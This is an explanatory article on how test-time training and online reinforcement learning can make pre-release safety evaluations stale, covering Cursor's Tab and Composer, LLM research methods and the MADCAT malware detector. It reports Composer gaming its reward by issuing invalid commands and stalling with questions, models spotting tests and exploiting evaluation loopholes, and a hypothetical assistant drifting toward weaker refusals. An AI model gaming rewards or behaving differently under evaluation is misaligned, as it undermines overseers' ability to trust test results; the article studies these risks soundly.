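# Do pre-deployment safety evaluations still hold when a model updates its weights on unlabelled production data?

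## Testing a model before release, and what changes if it keeps learning

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside body such as a government AI safety institute, runs on an AI model before release. In a safety evaluation, testers check whether the model has abilities that could do serious harm, fails to refuse harmful requests, or behaves badly when working through a task on its own. They examine one version of the model, and people who rely on the results assume they describe the model in use. This is a fair assumption for most products because the developer stops changing the model before the tests begin. Some methods, however, let a model keep learning from the data it receives after release, so it begins to differ from the tested version with its first update.

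### Weights, training and distribution shift

A machine learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses an incomplete sentence to illustrate how training sets the weights: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." An untrained language model fills the gap more or less at random. Training compares its guess with the word that followed in the original text, changes the weights slightly to make that word more likely, and repeats this over millions of sentences.

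The standard way to work out those changes is gradient descent. A loss function gives a number for how wrong the model's output was. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and each training step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The same arithmetic works on a model that is already serving customers, provided there is a loss to compute.

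Computing a loss usually requires a correct answer, and correct answers cost money. For example, the developer of a spam filter trains it on emails that people have marked as spam or genuine. These marks are called labels, and the marked emails are labelled data. The emails that later arrive in users' inboxes have no labels. Most deployed models receive unlabelled data like this.

Suppose a spam filter was trained on a year of mail in which most spam advertised pills, and spammers have since moved on to fake parcel notices. The filter's weights haven't changed, and its old test score still describes how well it sorts the old mail, but it now lets more spam through. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. When the difference develops over time, as it does here, it is usually called concept drift.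 The developer can pay people to label a batch of new mail and train a new filter on it, but by then the spammers may have moved on again. This is why there is interest in models that adjust themselves to unlabelled data as it comes in.

### From training to release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual life of a language model as a sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training itself has stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model most of its knowledge, and post-training then shapes how it behaves, including which requests it refuses. Trained behaviour of this sort makes up the model's safeguards, in the sense the word has here. It sits in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. (Companies also put separate filters around their models,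 which are a different matter.)

Freezing a model means that the developer stops changing its weights. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to doing this for its Claude models. Each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and an updated version ships under a new ID. The commitment covers the weights and configuration but not the surrounding software, so Anthropic may still change the safety classifiers, the routing of requests or the logic that picks each word. It warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A frozen model's behaviour can therefore still vary, but anyone who notices a difference can rule out the weights as its cause.

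Tests for dangerous abilities measure how much a model could help someone who meant harm. In a typical biological weapons evaluation, experts give the model increasingly sophisticated requests and measure how much dangerous information it provides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

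Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests. A model may be able to write malware and still decline to do it, so a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about the model's ability. Ability and refusal can also change separately, which matters once the model starts updating its weights.

Other tests follow a model through a whole session. These matter most for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, often with access to files and other software. To test Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and lying to the user.

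All of these tests have a weakness even when a model's weights stay fixed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A model that keeps learning adds a second problem, because even a flawless test would have measured weights that are no longer in use.

### When the weights keep changing

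Test-time training updates a deployed model's weights by taking gradient steps on unlabelled inputs. Because these inputs come without correct answers, the method uses a self-supervised objective, a training goal that can be computed from the input alone. For example, the model might reconstruct a hidden part of an input or predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, which itself contains the answer. Test-time training is a form of test-time adaptation, which covers all methods that adjust a deployed model using unlabelled inputs. The usual aim is to keep up with distribution shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training data. But evaluators tested the original weights and users get the updated ones, so it is unclear how well the evaluation results still apply to the model in use.

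The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to generate malware and explains why, has limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. If the developer freezes CodeBot's weights, these findings hold until the next version. In a second scenario, the weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about exploiting them. Other users, many of them developers doing legitimate work, argue with its refusals. Complying tends to satisfy them, so CodeBot gradually refuses less. These changes happen without an attack or a decision to release a new version.

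CodeBot is a thought experiment and doesn't estimate how fast a real model would drift. It also learns from user feedback, which test-time training lacks. A model could gain hacking knowledge without that feedback, by training on text about exploits. In the example, however, CodeBot becomes less likely to refuse requests because complying pleased users. Experiments would have to test whether purely self-supervised updates can also weaken refusals.

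Many products seem to learn even though their weights don't change. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, the system looks up some text and adds it to the model's input. Researchers are extending this approach to agents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from deployment feedback with frozen weights, using models such as Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Stored text can change what a system does after its evaluation, but an operator can read and delete it. The Oxford group points out that there is no reliable method for removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

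### Which deployed systems learn from production data

Few companies document such learning, and the large general-purpose models mostly don't use it. The Oxford group wrote in January 2026 that continual learning, its term for models that update during use, had not reached frontier models at scale. In October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static".

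Companies can use production data for training even when a deployed model's weights are frozen. OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and that data from business customers is excluded by default. This fits the usual sequence if the company collects conversations, trains a new version and tests it before release. OpenAI does not state there how often it does this or which tests each new version has to pass.

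The best-documented exception is Cursor, a coding tool. Its owner, SpaceX, has since given it a new name, as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*; the accounts of its training date from before the change. The company began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns from the suggestions that users accept and reject. The method is reinforcement learning (the "RL" of the title), which adjusts the weights so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

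0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless *p* exceeds 25%. The calculation behind each update is valid only for data from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore had to put every new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, in front of users before it could take the next step, and a round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The authors call the approach unusual and note that most other providers release a new model only every few months. They mention no safety tests between checkpoints.

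By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a more capable model that edits code, reads files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts them into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including a benchmark called CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. Cursor therefore tests each version before release, even if there are several in a day. The description doesn't mention any test of refusals or dangerous abilities.

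Composer also provides examples of unwanted drift. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty for failure. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed through monitoring and changed the reward.

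Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool, so each such trick ends up as a bug report. That is plausible for faults that annoy users, but much less reassuring for safeguards, because a person who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to complain.

Microsoft's Foundry is a platform for building AI applications. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that since November its customers can apply reinforcement learning to supported models using their own organisation's data. Foundry's evaluations set baselines for quality, latency, cost and safety, the last of which the accounts of Cursor do not mention. Each improvement then becomes the baseline for the next.

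Comparing each version only with the one before can miss small losses that add up, especially when versions follow each other quickly. At one checkpoint every five hours, a month holds up to 144 of them. If each hypothetically lost a tenth of a percentage point on some test, too little for anyone to call a regression, the model could pass every comparison and still end the month more than 14 points down. Testing against the original version as well would expose the loss, if the tests covered the behaviour in question.

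Neither Cursor's models nor Foundry's are examples of test-time training in the strict sense. Cursor's Tab and Composer learn from what users do with their output, a signal that unlabelled inputs lack, and Composer's new weights have to pass a test before anyone uses them. Cursor does show that a company can run a commercial product on weights that are only hours old.

Methods that write new knowledge into a language model's weights after release, such as Google's sleep framework, are still at the research stage. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), another such project, trains a model on 20 facts one after another and checks whether the earlier ones remain usable. Its set-up illustrates a general difficulty, which is that testing the update procedure on the original weights does not show what it will do at the twentieth step. The procedure stays the same,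 but each update acts on weights that all the previous updates have altered. Outside language, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a robot model that responds, while planning, to surprises such as new lighting or an object lighter than expected.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype designed around the evaluation problem. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of sixteen levels, so each level represents an interval of possible values. The prototype trains new facts into the model by moving each weight only within its interval, so that rounding the updated weights gives back the released file. On published versions of two model families, Qwen3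 and Gemma, this method added 83–99% of a collection of facts. The facts came from material the researchers had chosen, not from live use.

An update leaves the original weight file unchanged but changes the model that runs. In one sequence of six updates, the first alone lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 8.2 points. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that the validation of the released model carries over to the updated one. Their method does let an operator remove the update and recover exactly the weights that the evaluators tested.

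## How test-time training changes a model's weights

Test-time training applies the gradient step of ordinary training to an input that has just arrived:

θ' = θ − α∇L(θ; x)

Here x is the input, θ is the set of weights before the update and θ' is the set after it. L is the self-supervised loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the learning rate. The formula contains no label, so a deployed system can compute the update as soon as it receives x.

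### One update, step by step

The modern form of the method comes from image recognition. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a network whose early layers turn an image into features, which are numbers that describe it. Two groups of later layers, called branches, use these features: one names the object in the picture, and the other predicts how far the picture has been rotated. The software rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so the correct answer for the rotation task is available without anyone labelling the image. Before release, the developer trains both branches together on labelled images.

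Suppose a user then uploads a photo of a dog in heavy snow. The update and the prediction go as follows:

1. The photo arrives without a label.
2. The software rotates copies of it, the rotation branch predicts the angle of each copy, and the loss measures how wrong the predictions are.
3. The software computes the gradient of this loss for the weights in the shared early layers.
4. Each of those weights moves a little against its gradient. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and took ten such steps per image.
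5. The object branch names the animal. Its own weights haven't changed, but the features it works from have.

Several methods for language models reverse the order. The model answers first and updates afterwards, so an input affects only what comes later.

### Three objectives that need no labels

Sun and colleagues tested the rotation task on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. When they restored the original weights after each image, the method beat a frozen version of the same network on all 15 kinds. When they carried the updated weights over from one image to the next, accuracy often rose by more than ten percentage points and never fell by more than 0.2. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so these results are now mostly of historical interest, but later work kept much of the design.

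The same experiments exposed a weakness of the rotation task, which teaches the model nothing useful about an image when the angle is too easy or impossible to work out. On video frames, accuracy for dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6%, while accuracy for airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the airplane pictures had black margins on two sides, which gave away the angle. Others showed a plane against open sky, where even a person often couldn't tell which way up the picture was.

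*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) replaced the rotation task with masked reconstruction. The method cuts an image into small patches, hides 75% of them, and trains the model to fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the reconstructed and real pixels. After 20 gradient steps on one image, the model classifies it, and the method restores the original weights.

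In earlier work, test-time training with a reconstruction task produced large gains in accuracy. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 63.0% on heavily pixelated photographs, from 17.4% to 30.5% on photographs with heavy random noise, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on drawings, cartoons and origami versions of familiar objects. Reconstruction also improved accuracy on objects such as frogs and lizards, which are often photographed from above and on which the rotation task had reduced accuracy.

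One of their tests is closer to the slow drift that occurs in deployment. It used American yearbook portraits spanning more than a century. The model trained on portraits from an earlier period, then classified later ones by gender. The gain was only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. Large improvements on artificially damaged images may therefore be weak evidence that an update helps with gradual change. *MADCAT* (Roh, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) has since applied masked reconstruction to Android malware, which does change gradually.

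For language models, the usual objective is next-token prediction. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on the questions users send, without the answers. The loss is the perplexity of the question, a measure of how poorly the model predicted its tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The update rule skips questions with a perplexity below roughly 20, since the model already predicts them well and training on them can do harm.

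On Meta's Llama 3 8B, this raised scores on medical questions from 0.127 to 0.237 and on geography questions from 0.245 to 0.321. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model can improve it by matching the style of the references without getting more facts right. The result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is more convincing because each problem has a clear right answer. The share of correct answers there rose from 76.1% to 80.7%.

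Those runs were offline, so the whole set of test questions was available for training. A live service has only the questions it has already received. When Hu and colleagues processed the questions as a stream and updated the model once every 100 questions, the medical score reached only 0.134. The gains in geography and finance were also smaller than in the offline runs, but the agriculture score was higher.

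Other methods of test-time adaptation use the model's own predictions instead of a self-supervised objective. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes some that train on pseudo-labels and others that minimise entropy, which makes the model's predictions more confident whether or not they are right.

### Training on a long text during use

Since 2025, much of the work on language models has shifted to handling very long inputs. Most language models use full attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Test-time training can store the earlier text in the weights instead.

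Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limit attention to a window of about 8,000 tokens. As the model processes a text, it takes one gradient step on the next-token loss for each batch of about 1,000 tokens, so information from outside the window survives only in the weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, their 3-billion-weight model predicted the next token slightly better than one with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. However, it was poor at retrieving details. It found a pass-key hidden in texts of the same length 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention.

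To prepare the model for these updates, Tandon and colleagues simulate the later gradient steps during the original training and choose starting weights that give a low loss after them, a technique called meta-learning. In a small experiment without this preparation, the updates barely helped. The design also has the model train on text it writes itself, taking a gradient step once its output fills a batch.

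Other researchers add test-time updates to existing models. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, divide a text into chunks. The model processes each chunk with its current weights and then updates them, so the first chunk still runs on the original weights. They tested the method on RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-text tasks, with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The method raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4,000. The comparison is fair because the versions with and without the method both received the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, but this also means that adding the method to an existing model takes considerable training.

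The benefit nearly disappeared on more realistic material. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested in-place updates on 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 115,000 tokens each. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.4% to 33.6%, while that of Qwen3-4B fell from 27.2% to 25.4%. Wu and colleagues suspected that the other passages outweighed the few containing the answer, because every chunk changed the weights with equal strength.

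One experiment used annotations that mark where each answer is. Larger updates on the chunks containing the answer raised Llama's accuracy from 33.6% to 37.8%, while larger updates on irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. No such annotations exist in real use, so the paper's method estimates a chunk's relevance from how strongly the model's internal state at that chunk predicts the words of the user's question, then scales the chunk's learning rate up or down. This brought accuracy to 37.4% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. The results show how much the effect of an update rule depends on the text it is applied to.

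Poor recall may also be specific to certain designs. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that models with up to 1.3 billion weights still found a pass-key more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as their training texts.

### Why a step without labels can help

The update formula contains no term for the task that users care about, so a step that makes a model better at predicting rotations could leave its object recognition unchanged or make it worse. According to Sun and colleagues, the step helps if the gradients of the two tasks' losses point in similar directions.

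For a small step, the loss on the main task changes as follows:

main loss after ≈ main loss before − α × (∇L_main · ∇L)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the main loss falls.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the main task is (1, 0), the self-supervised gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the learning rate is 0.1. The self-supervised update changes the weights by −0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.06, −0.08). The inner product of the two gradients is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the main loss falls by about 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A step on the main task would need a label and would lower the main loss by about 0.1, so the unlabelled step achieves 60% of that reduction.

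If the self-supervised gradient were (−0.6, 0.8), the main loss would rise by 0.06, by the same calculation. With a gradient of (0, 1), it would hardly change. In the original example, the second weight moves by 0.08, which does not help the main task but may change any other behaviour that depends on that weight, such as a refusal.

Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough update lowers the main loss when the inner product between the gradients of the main and self-supervised losses is clearly positive. The proof assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which deep networks don't have. They therefore measured the inner product in their real network, on 75 test sets covering 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. Test sets with a larger inner product tended to gain more accuracy from the updates, with a correlation of 0.93 when the weights were reset after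 each image and 0.89 when the updates carried over.

Hu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language. They compare the gradient for predicting a question with the gradient for predicting its correct answer. Across 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs, the inner product of the two gradients was zero or positive in 98.75% of batches. This supports their method for questions in the four subjects they tested, but it isn't evidence about requests the developer wants the model to refuse, which they did not measure.

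An operator can't check the condition for the input that is about to change the model, because the gradient of the main task depends on the correct label, which a deployed system doesn't have. Researchers can check the condition on labelled test data.

Gandelsman and colleagues object that the condition explains little, because it replaces one unknown, the new data, with another, a self-supervised task whose gradients happen to align. They explain the benefit as a compromise between two sources of error. A frozen model relies entirely on training data that no longer represents its inputs, while a model trained from scratch on a single new input would fit that input's quirks. Test-time training falls between the two because it starts from trained weights and takes only a few steps.

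They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that combines statistics from the training data with a single test input. At least one nonzero weight on the test input gives a lower expected error than zero weight. The theorem covers average error over many inputs, so individual predictions can still get worse, and an operator can't use it to choose the weight.

### Which weights change, and for how long

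Most methods update only part of the model. In the image networks, the layers that produce features change while the part that makes the final prediction stays fixed. Tandon and colleagues update only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the model's blocks. These layers process each token separately and hold much of a model's knowledge. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release. In their version with 760 million weights, 88 million change during use.

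Feng and colleagues update one matrix in selected MLP layers. *EASE-TTT* (2026) describes a lighter option that changes only the weights that determine what the attention mechanism looks for in a text. The stored representation of the text stays fixed, so the system doesn't have to reprocess the whole text after every step.

Hu and colleagues keep all the original weights fixed and train an adapter using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it contains 131,072. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until the first update. Removing the adapter restores the original model. After training on questions from their four subjects, models with an adapter kept more of their mathematical ability than models in which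 all the weights had changed.

How long an update lasts matters at least as much as its size. There are three arrangements:

- Resetting updates last for one input. The system then returns to the original weights, as in Gandelsman and colleagues' experiments. Feng and colleagues do the same at the end of each document.
- Session-persistent updates last until a conversation ends. In the set-up that Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, define, a chat service answers each message, trains an adapter on it and uses that adapter for the next answer. It discards the adapter when the session is over.
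- Continual updates have no end point. Each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced, as in the version of Sun and colleagues' method that carries weights from image to image.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs and makes one update for each. If it resets the weights after each input, it may use 10,000 different sets of weights, but each is one update away from the original, and the order of the inputs makes no difference. If it updates continually, the last set is 10,000 updates away from the original and depends on all the earlier inputs. Schirmer and colleagues therefore treat a continually adapting model as a sequence of models, which they compare with the fixed model the developer trained.

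Carrying updates over clearly helps when the shift in the data is lasting. In Sun and colleagues' tests on damaged versions of larger photographs, accuracy was still rising near the end of a stream of 50,000 images. They suggest that the model benefits from being free to forget its original training data. That is reasonable for a classifier that will only see the new kind of image, but a language model also learned its safeguards before release and might forget those too.

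### How it differs from similar techniques

Several other techniques also make a deployed system respond to new information. They differ in what changes and where the information goes.

| Technique | What changes | Where the new information is |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The input | Text or examples in the current conversation |
| Retrieval | The input | Documents that the system searches |
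| Conversation memory | The input | Saved notes from earlier conversations |
| Scheduled fine-tuning | The weights | A new version, which the developer can test before release |
| Test-time training | The weights | Updated weights, which the system uses straight away |

A model can be given a long contract in three similar ways. A user can paste it into the conversation (in-context learning), or the system can search it for relevant clauses (retrieval). Neither changes the weights. The third way is to train a temporary adapter on the contract and then discard the text. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) describes several methods of this kind, including one that makes the change permanent. It warns that storing a particular text in the weights often damages a model's general ability to follow instructions.

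Some systems retrieve passages similar to the user's input and take gradient steps on them before answering. The answer therefore comes from changed weights, which a test of the original weights did not cover. Hu and colleagues reserve the name "test-time training" for these systems and call their own method "test-time learning", although it also takes gradient steps on unlabelled inputs.

Test-time training is hardest to distinguish from ordinary text processing in language models with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text and revise it with each token. Earlier work cited by Tandon and colleagues showed that some of these layers, including linear attention, are mathematically the same as taking gradient steps on a small set of weights. On that view, models with such layers do test-time training whenever they process text, even though they would not usually be described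 as learning after release. However, what they store is normally discarded along with the text, and the same process runs during any evaluation, so testers see its effects.

An update doesn't need a visible training loop. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) calculates the weight change directly from values the model has already computed for the prompt, and applies it before the model starts to answer. The answer therefore comes from altered weights, even though the update looks more like a step in processing the prompt than like training.

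Scheduled fine-tuning can closely resemble test-time training. Roh and colleagues' malware detector adapts to data grouped by month, which resembles a regular retraining schedule, but it uses a self-supervised objective, whereas conventional retraining would need newly labelled apps. If a company trained a model overnight on the day's unlabelled messages and deployed it in the morning without testing it, the schedule would make little difference, because users would still be relying on weights that no one had evaluated.

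## Malware detectors that adapt to new malware without labels

Malware is software that harms the person who runs it, for example by stealing data or opening a way in for an attacker. Antivirus companies use machine learning to recognise it because new samples arrive faster than people can examine them. Malware detection is a good place to study test-time training because the data shifts quickly and researchers have measured the effects over many years. The main example is MADCAT, an Android malware detector that Roh and colleagues presented in 2025 at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML.

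### Why malware changes

Many Android malware detectors classify an app without running it. They check its files for features such as the permissions it requests, the Android functions (APIs) it calls and the web addresses in its code, and record each feature as 1 if present or 0 if absent. The model learns which combinations are typical of malware.

Malware authors can therefore escape detection by changing these features without changing what the app does. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes them swapping one API call for another, using newly introduced Android services, or altering the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. The SoumniBot trojan, for example, scrambles its manifest to hinder analysis. Malware developers also often submit early versions to public detection tools (*Trident*, 2026), which can show them what still gets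 caught.

Harmless apps change as well, because Android gains new functions and programmers adopt them. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) distinguish these changes from those caused by new malware. New functions in harmless apps mostly change what the inputs look like, whereas new malware changes the relationship between features and labels, so a combination of features that once indicated a harmless app may now indicate a malicious one. On two Android datasets, the detectors they tested were consistently less confident about malicious apps than about harmless ones, which suggests that drift affects malware more.

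Researchers disagree about how suddenly malware changes. Alam and colleagues found that the distance between new apps and the training data grew over the first year of testing, and they designed their method for gradual change. In *CITADEL*, Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025) describe malware drift as often abrupt and unpredictable. Windows data from March to December 2024 gives some support to the second view. In these data, Li and Bertino (2025) counted 81 to 126 malware families each month for *LFreeDA*, and 27–50% of them had not appeared the month before. Gradual change is easier to handle for a method that updates its old weights in small steps.

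### Why labels arrive late

The usual remedy is to label new samples and retrain the detector. *CITADEL* puts the number of new Android malware samples at more than 300,000 a month, or about 10,000 a day. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) quotes an estimate that an average company can label about 80 samples a day by hand, which is less than 1% of the new ones.

Automated analysis helps, but it has its own delays. Alam and colleagues report long queues for sandboxes, which run suspicious programs in isolation and record what they do. Researchers often use VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus products. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as benign if none did, and excluded the rest. But earlier research found that the products' verdicts take about a year to settle, so a label assigned in the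 first week may be wrong.

Companies therefore choose which samples to label. *DRMD*, a paper on a detector trained by reinforcement learning, describes modern pipelines as combining a classifier with monthly active learning and a rejection mechanism. In active learning, people label the samples expected to improve the model most, often those with the least certain predictions. Rejection sets uncertain cases aside for a person to inspect.

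A few well-chosen labels can help a great deal. Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN, an Android malware detector, on apps from 2014 and tested it on about 72,000 apps from the next two years. They retrained it monthly with different numbers of new labels. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over the two years.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | Score |
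|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 |

The first 709 labels, about nine days of work at 80 a day, brought more than half of the possible improvement. Real streams are much larger, and labelling even 1% of 300,000 samples a month would take 3,000 labels a month. A method that uses no labels should still have to beat both a method that uses a few and a detector that never changes.

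### Testing in time order

For years, published results understated the problem because many researchers used cross-validation, which splits a dataset into several parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. If the split ignores dates, the model can train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the training data probably includes relatives of almost everything in the test. When a new family appears after deployment, the detector has not trained on any of its members.

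Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third condition matters because of the way researchers usually score detectors. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

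F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of benign apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 80 and raises 18 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.81. If 500 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector catches 400 and raises 10 false alarms, and its F1 rises to 0.88.

Pendlebury and colleagues summarise performance over time by plotting the monthly scores and calculating the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. The table above uses this measure. For example, if the monthly scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the first two average 0.75 and the last two average 0.55, so the result is the average of those, 0.65.

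When they replaced cross-validation with a time-ordered test, DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58, and the F1 of another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. DREBIN and a deep-learning detector scored about equally in cross-validation. In the time-ordered test, DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, but the deep-learning detector did better over the full two years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended *TESSERACT*, repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from five years, and DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.47. They found weaker drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figures may overstate the problem for other file types.

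Time-ordered tests can also show which errors increase. The *LAMDA* experiments include a simple neural network trained on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed 2.5% of malware among apps from the same period and 64% among apps from 2018 to 2025, while its false alarm rate fell from 2.6% to 1.1%. Its weights had not changed, so a test result for a frozen detector also goes out of date. This is dangerous because the detector lets more malware through without giving users more false warnings.

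This weakens the case for freezing as a safe default. A frozen model becomes less accurate than it was when evaluators tested it, even though its weights are the same. An adapting model might lose less accuracy, but it would run on untested weights.

### How MADCAT works

MADCAT has three parts: an encoder that compresses an app's features, a decoder that tries to rebuild the features from the compressed version, and a classification head that uses the compressed version to classify the app as malware or benign. The data comes from APIGraph, a collection of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, and represents each app by 1,159 binary features.

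Roh and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together on apps from 2012 to 2014. For each app, the software hides a random 30% of the features by default (about 348 of 1,159), and the decoder has to predict the hidden values.

The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a hidden feature is present and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss for that feature is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to learn which features tend to occur together. For instance, an app that requests permission to send text messages probably also calls the function that sends them.

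The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the head, this time on complete, labelled feature lists. The head makes its decision without the decoder.

After deployment, the software masks each new app in the same way and updates the encoder with one gradient step to reduce the reconstruction loss. The original head then classifies the app using the updated encoder's output.

The head's weights stay as they were in 2014. The encoder is meant to learn the feature combinations in newer apps while still representing them in a form that the old head can use. As with the rotation task, the loss does not enforce this compatibility with the head, so whether the method works has to be tested experimentally.

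Roh and colleagues divided the apps from 2015 to 2018 by month, used 70% of each month's apps for updates and held back the other 30%. The data contained roughly nine benign apps for each malicious one, so in the main experiment they removed benign apps at random until the two groups were equal in size. On these figures, an average month supplied about 500 apps for updates, so the encoder took about 500 steps.

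The paper does not state whether the updates carried over from one month to the next. If they did, the detector at the end of 2018 was about 24,000 gradient steps from the version trained on the 2012–2014 data, rather than a few hundred.

### What the experiments found

The comparison model was an ordinary neural network trained on the same years, without encoder–decoder training or updates. Its F1 score declined gradually from 2015 to 2018, while MADCAT's stayed fairly steady and was higher throughout. The decline fits the *LAMDA* results on APIGraph, where a similar network trained only on 2012 data scored 85.8 out of 100 on apps from 2013 and 63.9 on apps from 2015 to 2018.

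MADCAT differs from the frozen model in its original training as well as in its later updates, and learning to fill in hidden features might make a detector more durable even without updates. The results are therefore better evidence for the combination of training and updates than for the updates alone. Testing MADCAT with its encoder frozen after 2014 would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report such a test.

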